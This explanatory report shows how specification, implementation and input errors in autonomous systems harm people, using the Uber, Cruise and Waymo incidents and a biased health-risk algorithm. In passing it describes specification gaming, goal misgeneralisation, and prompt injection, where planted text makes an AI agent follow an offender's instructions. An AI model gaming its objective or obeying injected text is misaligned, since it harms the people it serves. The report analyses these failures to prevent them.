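# How Programming Errors and Bad Inputs Make Autonomous Systems Harm People

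## What programming errors, input errors and harmful actions are

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, programs that benefit agencies use to start and stop payments, many warehouse and hospital robots, and AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. These systems sometimes harm people even though nobody intended it. The designers may have specified the wrong behavior, the finished system may not do what they specified, or it may act on false information. Often more than one of these happens before someone is hurt.

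"Malfunction" is a poor word for much of this harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, uses "accidental" for harm that nobody intended, and notes that a system can carry out its task effectively while bringing about what its designers tried to avoid. It also says investigators should trace each failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction before they blame the objective. Different failures need different repairs, since even a program with flawless code will act on a typing error in a database.

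### One decision, from wish to correction

An imaginary pension agency intends to pay people while they are alive and stop when they die. A computer cannot use this intention directly, so an official writes a specification, a statement of what the system should do, which can take the form of rules, an objective or instructions in ordinary language. She specifies that payment should stop when the death register contains an entry for the pensioner. The register entry is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the agency cares about, which is whether the pensioner has died. The official may also have forgotten a case, such as an entry that later turns out to be false.

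Programmers then turn the specification into code, and may leave out a condition or reverse a comparison. For systems that learn, engineers instead train a model, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters until it scores well on examples or collects a high reward. Training can cause errors that no one finds by reading code. DeepMind (2022) describes "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, which can happen even when the specification used in training was correct.

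The finished program takes an input, in this case the nightly copy of the register. An input can be false or incomplete, the system can misread it, or someone can plant it. The program uses the input to make a decision (this pensioner is dead) and then takes an action (no payment on Friday). The harm from a wrong decision depends on what the action can affect. If the program only marked a file for a clerk to check, the same mistake would take up a few minutes of the clerk's time.

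The last step is correction, when somebody notices the action and undoes it. Correction fails if people learn of the action too late or have no procedure for undoing it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) compared the operators of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. Similarly, operators may be fully able to switch the machine off but not know that they should until it is too late.

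Safety engineers have standard names for the checks made during development. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists them in order. Developers specify the properties the system should have, and validate them by asking whether these are the right properties to want. They then design and implement the system, and verify that it matches the specification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps this structure. Validation can catch a bad rule and verification can catch bad code, but neither establishes that the data the system receives later, such as a new register entry, will be true.

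### The three errors

A specification error is a difference between what the designers specified and what they wanted, and it remains even if the system follows the specification perfectly. An implementation error is a difference between the specification and what the code or trained model does. An input error is false, incomplete, misread or planted information that the system acts on. In ordinary speech, "programming error" covers both specification and implementation errors, but fixing a specification error requires changing the specification, while fixing an implementation error requires changing the program.

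Computer scientists normally give the specification authority over the program, so when the two disagree, programmers revise the program. *A logical framework to model software development by multiple agents* (2022) contrasts this with science, where scientists revise a theory that disagrees with the world. The paper acknowledges that in practice specifications are sometimes incorrect or unrealistic, and then the specification has to change.

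Researchers often distinguish between the ideal, design and revealed specifications of systems that learn, following a 2018 article by Ortega and Maini. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the distinction with a robot that carries a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does in operation. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), crediting Ortega and Maini, defines misspecification as the gap between the ideal and design specifications.

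A little notation ties these levels to the errors. Let *x* be the true facts of a case and *x′* the information that the system receives. Write *I*(*x*) for the action that the designers would want on those facts, *D*(*x*) for the action that the design specification prescribes, and *R*(*x*) for the action that the finished system takes when it receives *x*. The person affected should get *I*(*x*) and in fact gets *R*(*x′*). Then:

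- there is a specification error in this case if *D*(*x*) ≠ *I*(*x*);
- there is an implementation error if *R*(*x*) ≠ *D*(*x*);
- there is an input error if *x′* ≠ *x*.

If all three pairs are equal, the person gets the right action. The converse does not hold, because two errors can cancel, so a system with a clean record may contain both. Behaviour in the field is *R*(*x′*), so a revealed specification that looks wrong may come from a bad program or from a good program with bad data. The three levels alone do not make this distinction clear.

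Rudner and Toner give several reasons why designers write down something other than what they want. Complicated surroundings and aims are hard to translate into simple equations. Even simple aims are hard to learn when they take a long time or many successive decisions to reach, though in this report's terms this difficulty is equally a source of implementation errors. Systems also meet situations that no designer foresaw. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call it specification gaming when a system scores well by satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare it to a student who copies homework to get the right answers and learns nothing.

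*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a difference between the specified goal and the human one does not by itself show a serious defect, because the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the actions open to the system. For example, leaving staircases out of a mug robot's formula does no harm if the robot works in a bungalow.

The line between specification and implementation is partly a convention. *Alignment of Language Agents* counts the training environment and the training algorithm as parts of the specification, so a badly chosen environment is a specification error. Rudner and Toner use the word only for the objective. The definition used here is narrower than the first of these, so a model that fails to learn what the written statement requires has an implementation error, even if the engineers' choices looked sensible.

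### A test for telling them apart

The tester first corrects the input and runs the system again, which in the notation above replaces *R*(*x′*) with *R*(*x*). If the harm disappears, the input was at fault. If the harm remains, the tester compares what the system did, *R*(*x*), with the written specification, *D*(*x*). If the system departed from the specification, there is an implementation error. If it followed the specification, the specification is wrong.

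Suppose the pension agency stops paying Margaret Hale, who is still alive. Under its program's specification, a death register entry counts only if the name, date of birth and pension number all match the pensioner's. While recording someone else's death, a clerk at the register office selected Mrs Hale from a list by mistake, so all three match. When the testers correct the entry and run the program again, Mrs Hale gets her pension. This is an input error, and the programmers could not have found it by reading their code.

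In another version of the story, the register is accurate and a different Margaret Hale, born on the same day, has died. The specification still requires all three items to match, but the programmer forgot to compare the pension numbers. The register has no mistake to correct, so running the program again stops the pension again. This is an implementation error, because the program stops a pension that the specification requires it to pay.

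In a second version of the case, the death and the accurate register are the same, but the official wrote that a matching name and date of birth are enough. The program follows this specification and again stops the pension, so the error is in the specification. Neither Mrs Hale nor anyone who had only the program could tell the two versions apart, because they differ only in one line of the official's memorandum. An agency that keeps no written specification therefore cannot complete the test, and can only argue afterwards about what it meant.

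Errors can also combine. In a variation on the example of the clerk who picked the wrong line, the program is again correct and the strict rule about three items applies, but the specification has a rule for stopping a pension and none for restarting one. The register office corrects the entry after three weeks, and Mrs Hale still gets nothing. If the testers start the program afresh with the corrected register, it pays her, which points to the input. If they let it continue with her file already closed, it still doesn't pay her, exactly as specified, which points to the specification. Both findings are right. The missing rule did no harm while every entry was true, and the false entry alone would have cost her three weeks' money. Together they stop her pension until someone intervenes by hand. When a system keeps a memory of earlier decisions, one rerun is therefore not enough, and the tester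 should keep looking after finding one error until the harm has actually gone.

The clerk's mistake could arguably be classed as a specification error instead. The agency wanted to pay living people, and it knew, or should have known, that registers contain mistakes. Yet it chose a rule that acts on a single entry without a letter to the pensioner. The test identifies a change that would have prevented this particular harm, but it does not settle who should have foreseen the harm. Where false inputs are common and the action is severe, a rule that accepts every input without checking it departs from what its designers wanted, and correcting records one at a time will not fix that.

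An example from robotics raises the same doubt. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, imagines a woman in Riley County, Kansas, who asks her voice-controlled car to take her blind father to Manhattan. She means the nearby town, but the car drives him to New York. Adding "Kansas" to the request would have prevented the harm, so under the test the incomplete instruction is an input error. Yet most people would also want the car to ask which Manhattan she meant before driving a blind man halfway across the country.

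### Cold actions and exploitable actions

The errors describe how an action came about, while two further terms describe the action itself. A cold action follows the system's rule but ignores hardship or circumstances that a decent person would have weighed. The program that closes Mrs Hale's file on the day before her rent is due has no field for rent, and nothing in it corresponds to either indifference or concern. An action can be cold without any error. Suppose that her husband had really died, that the agency immediately took back a payment made after his death, and that she had already spent the money on the funeral. If the legislature wanted exactly this, with no hardship clause, then the record, code and rule contain no error, but the action is still cold.

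An exploitable action is one that an offender can reliably trigger and use against someone. For example, if one forged entry can stop a pension overnight, a nephew could use that threat to pressure his aunt into signing a deed. Colledanchise describes how thieves could repeatedly block a domestic robot's way home with cardboard boxes, making it reroute until it enters an alley where they can steal it. The thieves don't tamper with its hardware or software, and the robot avoids obstacles as designed. AI agents can be exploited in a similar way through prompt injection, in which an offender plants text in material that the agent reads and then follows as an instruction. In all these cases, the malice is entirely the offender's, and the attack relies on the machine's predictability, which is normally desirable. Colledanchise's cases and the pension example are invented, so they show that such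 attacks are conceivable but not how often they happen.

### The history, and how much evidence there is

Wiener's article, published in *Science* in May 1960, is still the usual starting point. He argues that people should expect unsatisfactory results if they communicate their purpose to a machine incompletely. If the machine is too fast or its action too irrevocable for them to interfere, they had better be sure that the purpose put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He compares this to magic in stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for his son, who was killed by the machinery at his factory. Wiener also imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped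 six months earlier, and a machine trained on war games that might win on points even if the nation did not survive. He had observed checkers programs that learned, within 10 to 20 hours of play, to beat the people who had programmed them. This supports his claim that machines can exceed their makers' understanding, but he based his claim about harm on fables and hypothetical cases rather than actual incidents.

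The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, studied control system failures and sorted them by the stage at which the primary cause arose. According to FMLink's 2004 trade report *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause in 44 per cent of 34 incidents. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20 per cent, design and implementation for 15, operation and maintenance for 15, and installation and commissioning for 6. The HSE's stages do not match the three errors exactly, but its finding is the best-known evidence that written requirements cause trouble more often than code does.

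The 44 per cent figure represents only 15 of 34 incidents, and if HSE had assigned four of those to later changes instead, the two causes would have been level. There is also no reason to treat the incidents as a representative sample, because HSE's declared purpose in *Out of control* (2003) was to raise awareness through incidents in which obvious defects could have been prevented. The incidents are old, too, since the 2003 edition repeats the 1995 analysis unchanged. Adelard, the consultancy that led the preparatory project for a successor, reported that HSE planned to include more incidents in it. HSE maintains that the lessons still apply. This is plausible for industrial controls, but incidents from before 1995 cannot show how often specification is to blame in driverless cars or AI agents.

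*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), classifies the ways AI can become dangerous but does not count how often each occurs. It separates dangers that arise before deployment from those that arise after, and divides each group by origin: on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, or independently, meaning that the system modifies itself. Bugs in the source code and goals misaligned with human values are both mistakes before deployment. A misheard command, such as "recognize speech" heard as "wreck a nice beach", is a mistake after deployment, but the paper groups deliberate lies to the system with hacking. Environmental causes include a cosmic ray that flips one bit in memory.

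Yampolskiy's taxonomy records when a danger entered a system and whether somebody intended it. It does not separate a wrong rule from wrong code, a distinction that anyone repairing the system needs. Yampolskiy considers deliberately malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety, and he thinks a robot that becomes self-aware and rebels is probably the least likely route to danger. He argues for this ranking chiefly on the grounds that a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault, and he gives no frequencies. Colledanchise expects accidental threats from robots to become the most frequent, because careless or inexperienced users will outnumber attackers. The two views are compatible, since one concerns the severity of the worst case and the other the number of cases, but neither author had a set of incidents to check them against.

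## Rules that leave out a case: driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the evidence from incidents that Yampolskiy and Colledanchise lacked. The cars record what their sensors detect and what their software does in response, so investigators can follow a decision in steps of a tenth of a second or less. Three cases are documented well enough to tell the errors apart: an Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, and Waymo robotaxis that have driven past stopped school buses since 2025. In all three, engineers had written rules that worked in the situation they expected.

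### From objects to manoeuvres

Driving software usually works in stages. In the first, perception, it uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to detect objects, and gives each one a position, a speed and a label such as "pedestrian". It then predicts each object's path from how the object has moved so far and what objects with that label normally do. Finally, the planning software chooses a speed and a steering angle that keep the car's path clear of the predicted ones.

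Each stage relies on the one before, so if the perception stage labels a person as a car, the prediction stage will project her path along a lane. The chain also needs assumptions about behaviour, because sensors can only measure the present. Someone standing at the kerb might step out at any moment, but a car that stopped for everyone at the kerb would never get down a busy street. The designers therefore build in assumptions that are usually right, such as that cars follow lanes and people cross at crossings.

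We can apply the previous section's terms by treating the perception system's output as the input, and the rules for prediction, planning and braking as the specification. A wrong label is then an input error, although an engineer repairing the classifier could equally call it an implementation error in that component.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. It was the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle, according to AP's *NTSB Releases Report on Fatal Self-Driving Accident* (2019).

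The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct its decisions. The following sequence comes from the agency's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Path predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
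| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

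The car detected her in plenty of time, but two rules kept its software from predicting that she would be in front of the car. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been. Without that record, it could not tell that she was moving, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software assumed she would move as objects with that label usually do, which for vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane usually means along the lane.

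Even if the software had labelled the woman a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept detecting the person and kept the pedestrian label. The NTSB is not quite consistent about why the software never labelled her correctly. One passage attributes the failure to her crossing away from a crosswalk, while another treats it as an example of the general difficulty of recognising objects.

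Uber's software had no rule for pedestrians who cross in the middle of the block, although the company knew that people do this. Its training course taught operators, who sat behind the wheel to supervise the car, to look out for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, another rule suppressed braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the rules permitted maximum braking only if it could still prevent the collision altogether.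 Because it no longer could, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before impact.

The rules also limited how quickly braking could build up. At the permitted 5 m/s³, the car needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking of 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Even without the delay, it could have slowed by only about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed the car to brake even when it could not avoid a collision. By the same rough calculation, the car would have slowed by about 16 mph under the new rules. That might not have saved Herzberg, but a slower impact would have given her a better chance.

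The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

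The unstable label was an input error. If the software had consistently labelled her a pedestrian from the start, it might have predicted her path in time. The specification errors were the discarded history, the missing crossing goal and the braking rules, all of which the car followed as designed. I think these mattered more, if only because labels are bound to waver in a system under development, and a sound specification has to allow for that. Uber's simulation partly supports this view. In it, a car running the software of September 2018 recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. But Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation does not show which change was enough.

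### Why prosecutors charged the operator

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, concluded in a letter that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a corporation. She did not explain her reasoning in the letter. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

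She was easier to prosecute partly because NTSB's findings gave prosecutors a clear breach of duty by one person. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, against company policy. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, including five of the six seconds before the crash. NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

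Uber's failings, by contrast, were spread across many decisions. In late 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It could review video of its operators, but investigators found no evidence that it had ever looked at this operator's video before the crash. Arizona's requirements for test cars with a person inside added little about safety to existing law, so Uber had few specific rules to break. Most importantly, Uber had designed its emergency response to depend on the operator. When that response failed, her part in the failure was the most visible, even though Uber had programmed the software not to brake.

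The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. It also listed as factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the state's weak oversight. But the agency does not assign blame, and it published its report eight months after Polk's decision.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

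Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated robotaxis with nobody inside to take over. After one of them injured a pedestrian on 2 October 2023, Cruise (2024) released a law firm's report on its dealings with regulators, along with a redacted root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into one timeline.

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver had just set off side by side from a traffic light when a woman started to cross ahead of them, against the pedestrian signal. The robotaxi's software correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane in time, and the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking across that lane. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's traffic code, which requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to take due care and reduce speed or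 take any other necessary action.

Oncoming traffic then blocked her way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but the planner checked each path only against the robotaxi's own. It had no step for checking whether two other road users might hit each other, or where that could send them. The Nissan struck her at about 22 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's lane, where the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

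Analysts disagree about whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that the software needed to order braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, about when she landed in the lane, but it did so half a second too late. A typical driver needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to an expected hazard, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable human would probably have hit her too. Koopman agrees on the timing but draws a different conclusion, because companies promote driverless cars for their sensors and superhuman reactions, and this car had several seconds' warning of trouble in the next lane. I find this a persuasive criticism of the design, but it doesn't show that a human would have done better.

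Nobody makes a similar defence of what happened next. The robotaxi's front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped with her underneath. Just before the impact, the lidar had little more in view than her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software wrongly inferred that she had hit the side of the car. The software's rules required an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but after a side collision they required the car to pull over to the outermost lane.

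The car was already in the outermost lane and should have stayed there under the rule, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove on and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The car stopped only because her body made one of its wheels turn at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. The law firm estimated that the car might otherwise have gone on for as much as 100 feet.

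There were two input errors, the misjudged side of impact and the bad map, and by Exponent's account correcting either would probably have kept the car still. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, but its analysis points to a specification error that is worse than either input error. After a collision, the software treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible pedestrian. It therefore made no difference that the car had lost track of the woman's label, because the rules already covered the possibility that it had hit a person. Even though it might have hit someone, the car was still programmed to drive on without waiting for anyone to look. Exponent says an alert human driver would have known that there had been an impact and would not have continued without investigating.

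The pull-over rule was sensible, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. It was meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this term suggests more safety than its definition requires. The definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so it takes no account of somebody trapped underneath. Cruise's remote assistants might have noticed the woman under the car, but it was already moving again when they connected.

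In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, quoted the company's description of the defect: the car might pull over when it should stay still, and this could happen after it hit a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". NHTSA was already investigating how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians.

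More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. According to the law firm, staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, sometimes over a failing internet connection, but did not mention it aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. Each rule makes sense on its own, but together they could make a car drive past the children.

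Waymo described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. A car would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus. If its software then determined that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, the car would drive on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still extended.

The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for some time before this behaviour appeared. The behaviour began with a release of 20 August 2025, in which Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated the car as being in the way when the car should have waited. The bad ordering of the two rules had apparently done no harm while this seldom happened beside a stopped school bus. Engineers who reviewed only the changed prediction software could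 easily have missed the problem.

The first event Waymo later traced to the defect happened on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

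The specification error was that no rule gave waiting for a school bus priority over staying out of its way, and the recall remedy changed this. The planner also received a bad input, which falsely indicated that the car was in the way. Correcting that input would also have kept the car in place, but Waymo was right to repair the rule, since no prediction software will be right every time.

The violations continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

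This time the immediate cause was a person's input error. The car had correctly stopped for a bus full of children, and a false answer led it to proceed. There may also be a specification error, because Waymo's design let a single reply from another state override the car's decision to stop. A cautious rule would treat the two possible mistakes differently, since waiting for a bus with its signals off delays the car by a few seconds, while passing one with its signals on could kill a child. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It is also looking at similar incidents in the city, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

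In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall had fixed their defect. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* and to NHTSA, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The Austin school district has documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

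Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That can be true even if the November update failed, because the later violations could have occurred mostly between November and March. The lack of citations is also weak evidence of improvement, because a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The query has not yet produced a finding. If it confirms that the update was inadequate, the most likely explanation is that a car could end up passing a bus in several ways and the update prevented only one of them. The remote assistant's wrong answer is an example of another way this can happen.

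Waymo has since had to add other cases. In May 2026 it recalled software because cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The fault was in how the cars responded to the flooding they had detected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes another recall in July, over cars that drove at speed in freeway construction zones.

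### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

Despite these failures, the best evidence, which concerns Waymo, suggests that driverless cars are less dangerous than human drivers. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, as quoted in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. That matches a peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's own researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano and published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, they found 92 per cent fewer pedestrian injury crashes than their human benchmark for the same cities.

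I take these figures seriously, with some reservations. Waymo produced them itself, and the result depends on how well the benchmark matches the roads and hours its cars drive. The figures are also of little use for comparing deaths. American traffic kills roughly 1.3 people per 100 million miles, so we would expect fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles of average driving, which is far too few for a comparison. The figures also cover only Waymo's cars, so they don't show that Uber's test cars of 2018 or Cruise's robotaxis were as safe.

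Suppose, however, that the figures are exactly right. They still would not show that a particular rule is sound, because the overall injury rate is an average over all the situations that a car meets:

*r* = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here each *s* is the share of driving done in one kind of situation, and each *r* on the right is the injury rate in that situation. A terrible rule for a rare situation may hardly change the total. Suppose human drivers have the same injury rate everywhere, and a driverless car has a tenth of that rate except near stopped school buses, where its rate is 50 times the human one. If one mile in 100,000 is near a stopped school bus, the car's overall rate is still 89.95 per cent lower than the human rate. A perfect school-bus rule would make it about 90 per cent lower, and no crash study could detect the difference.

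The numbers in that example are invented, but Waymo's real defect was even harder to see in injury statistics because it had caused no collisions. School-bus cameras, traffic citations and the company's own monitoring revealed it.

Uber's record before the Tempe crash would also have been reassuring. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents across the fleet while the cars were in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car hit something in only two, a bent bollard and a parked car. This record did not show that the software could not properly predict a person crossing in the middle of the block.

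A person who habitually passes school buses is a danger in only one car, but a bad rule in a fleet's software affects every car that runs it. Waymo's filing put the share of recalled vehicles with the defect at 100 per cent, because they all ran the same software. Shared software also lets a company correct thousands of cars in under two weeks, provided the correction works.

The average matters to a city deciding whether to allow driverless cars, because a large reduction in injuries could outweigh several bad rules. But a good average does not excuse leaving a known bad rule in place, because the company can usually fix the rule and keep the benefit. Waymo seems to have accepted this. It considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and its safety board still decided to recall the software. In Austin on 12 January, for example, people were driving five of the six vehicles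 that passed the bus.

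## Objectives that measure the wrong thing

Waymo's engineers could state what a car should do beside a stopped school bus, but for many tasks nobody can state the wanted result so directly. No formula determines which patients most need a nurse's help, or which of two answers is better for someone asking a chatbot for personal advice. Designers therefore choose a proxy and build a system to predict or increase it. The system can score very well on that proxy and still harm people, and testers may miss the harm if they use the same measure.

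### Predicting cost to find the sick

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. They use commercial algorithms to rank patients by risk because places are expensive. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools at a large academic hospital. Its main sample, from 2013 to 2015, contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, or about 100,000 patient-years. The hospital automatically put forward patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor received background information and a prompt to consider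 enrolment.

The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict what their care will cost in the following year. Its predictions are about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a later article on how health researchers choose proxies, argues that the model would therefore have passed a conventional validity check.

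The researchers then compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. Black patients had more severe diabetes, and based on earlier research, the gap in severity implies a 30 per cent difference in mortality.

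The gap came from past spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, hospitals and doctors had spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White ones. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other obstacles, such as transport, jobs and childcare, as well as discrimination by doctors and patients' distrust of the health system. Receiving too little care kept a patient's costs low, so the algorithm gave that patient a low score. This was a specification error, because the algorithm would still have ranked the wrong patients highest with accurate claims data and faultless code.

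The study's best-known result comes from a simulation in which correcting the bias raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers replaced White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used illness counts from the year the algorithm was predicting, which no developer would have in advance.

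In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, changing only the outcome each one predicted. They kept a third of the data out of training, then looked at the patients in that third whose scores were in the top 3 per cent.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group | Black share of the top group |
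|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group, from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. The new group also accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for that purpose. But they report that these programmes do not reduce costs overall, and that they work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. If so, total cost is a poor proxy even for a hospital that only wants to save money, and avoidable cost would be a better one.

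Doctors corrected little of the bias, although they had the final say over many enrolments and might have been expected to notice that some low-scoring patients were very ill. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, while choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each band of scores would have made it 26.9 per cent.

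### What has happened to such tools since

After the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, the company repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They kept the same sample, predictors and training process, so the whole improvement came from changing what the model predicted. The new index was still being tested when the study was published, and the researchers hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the algorithm.

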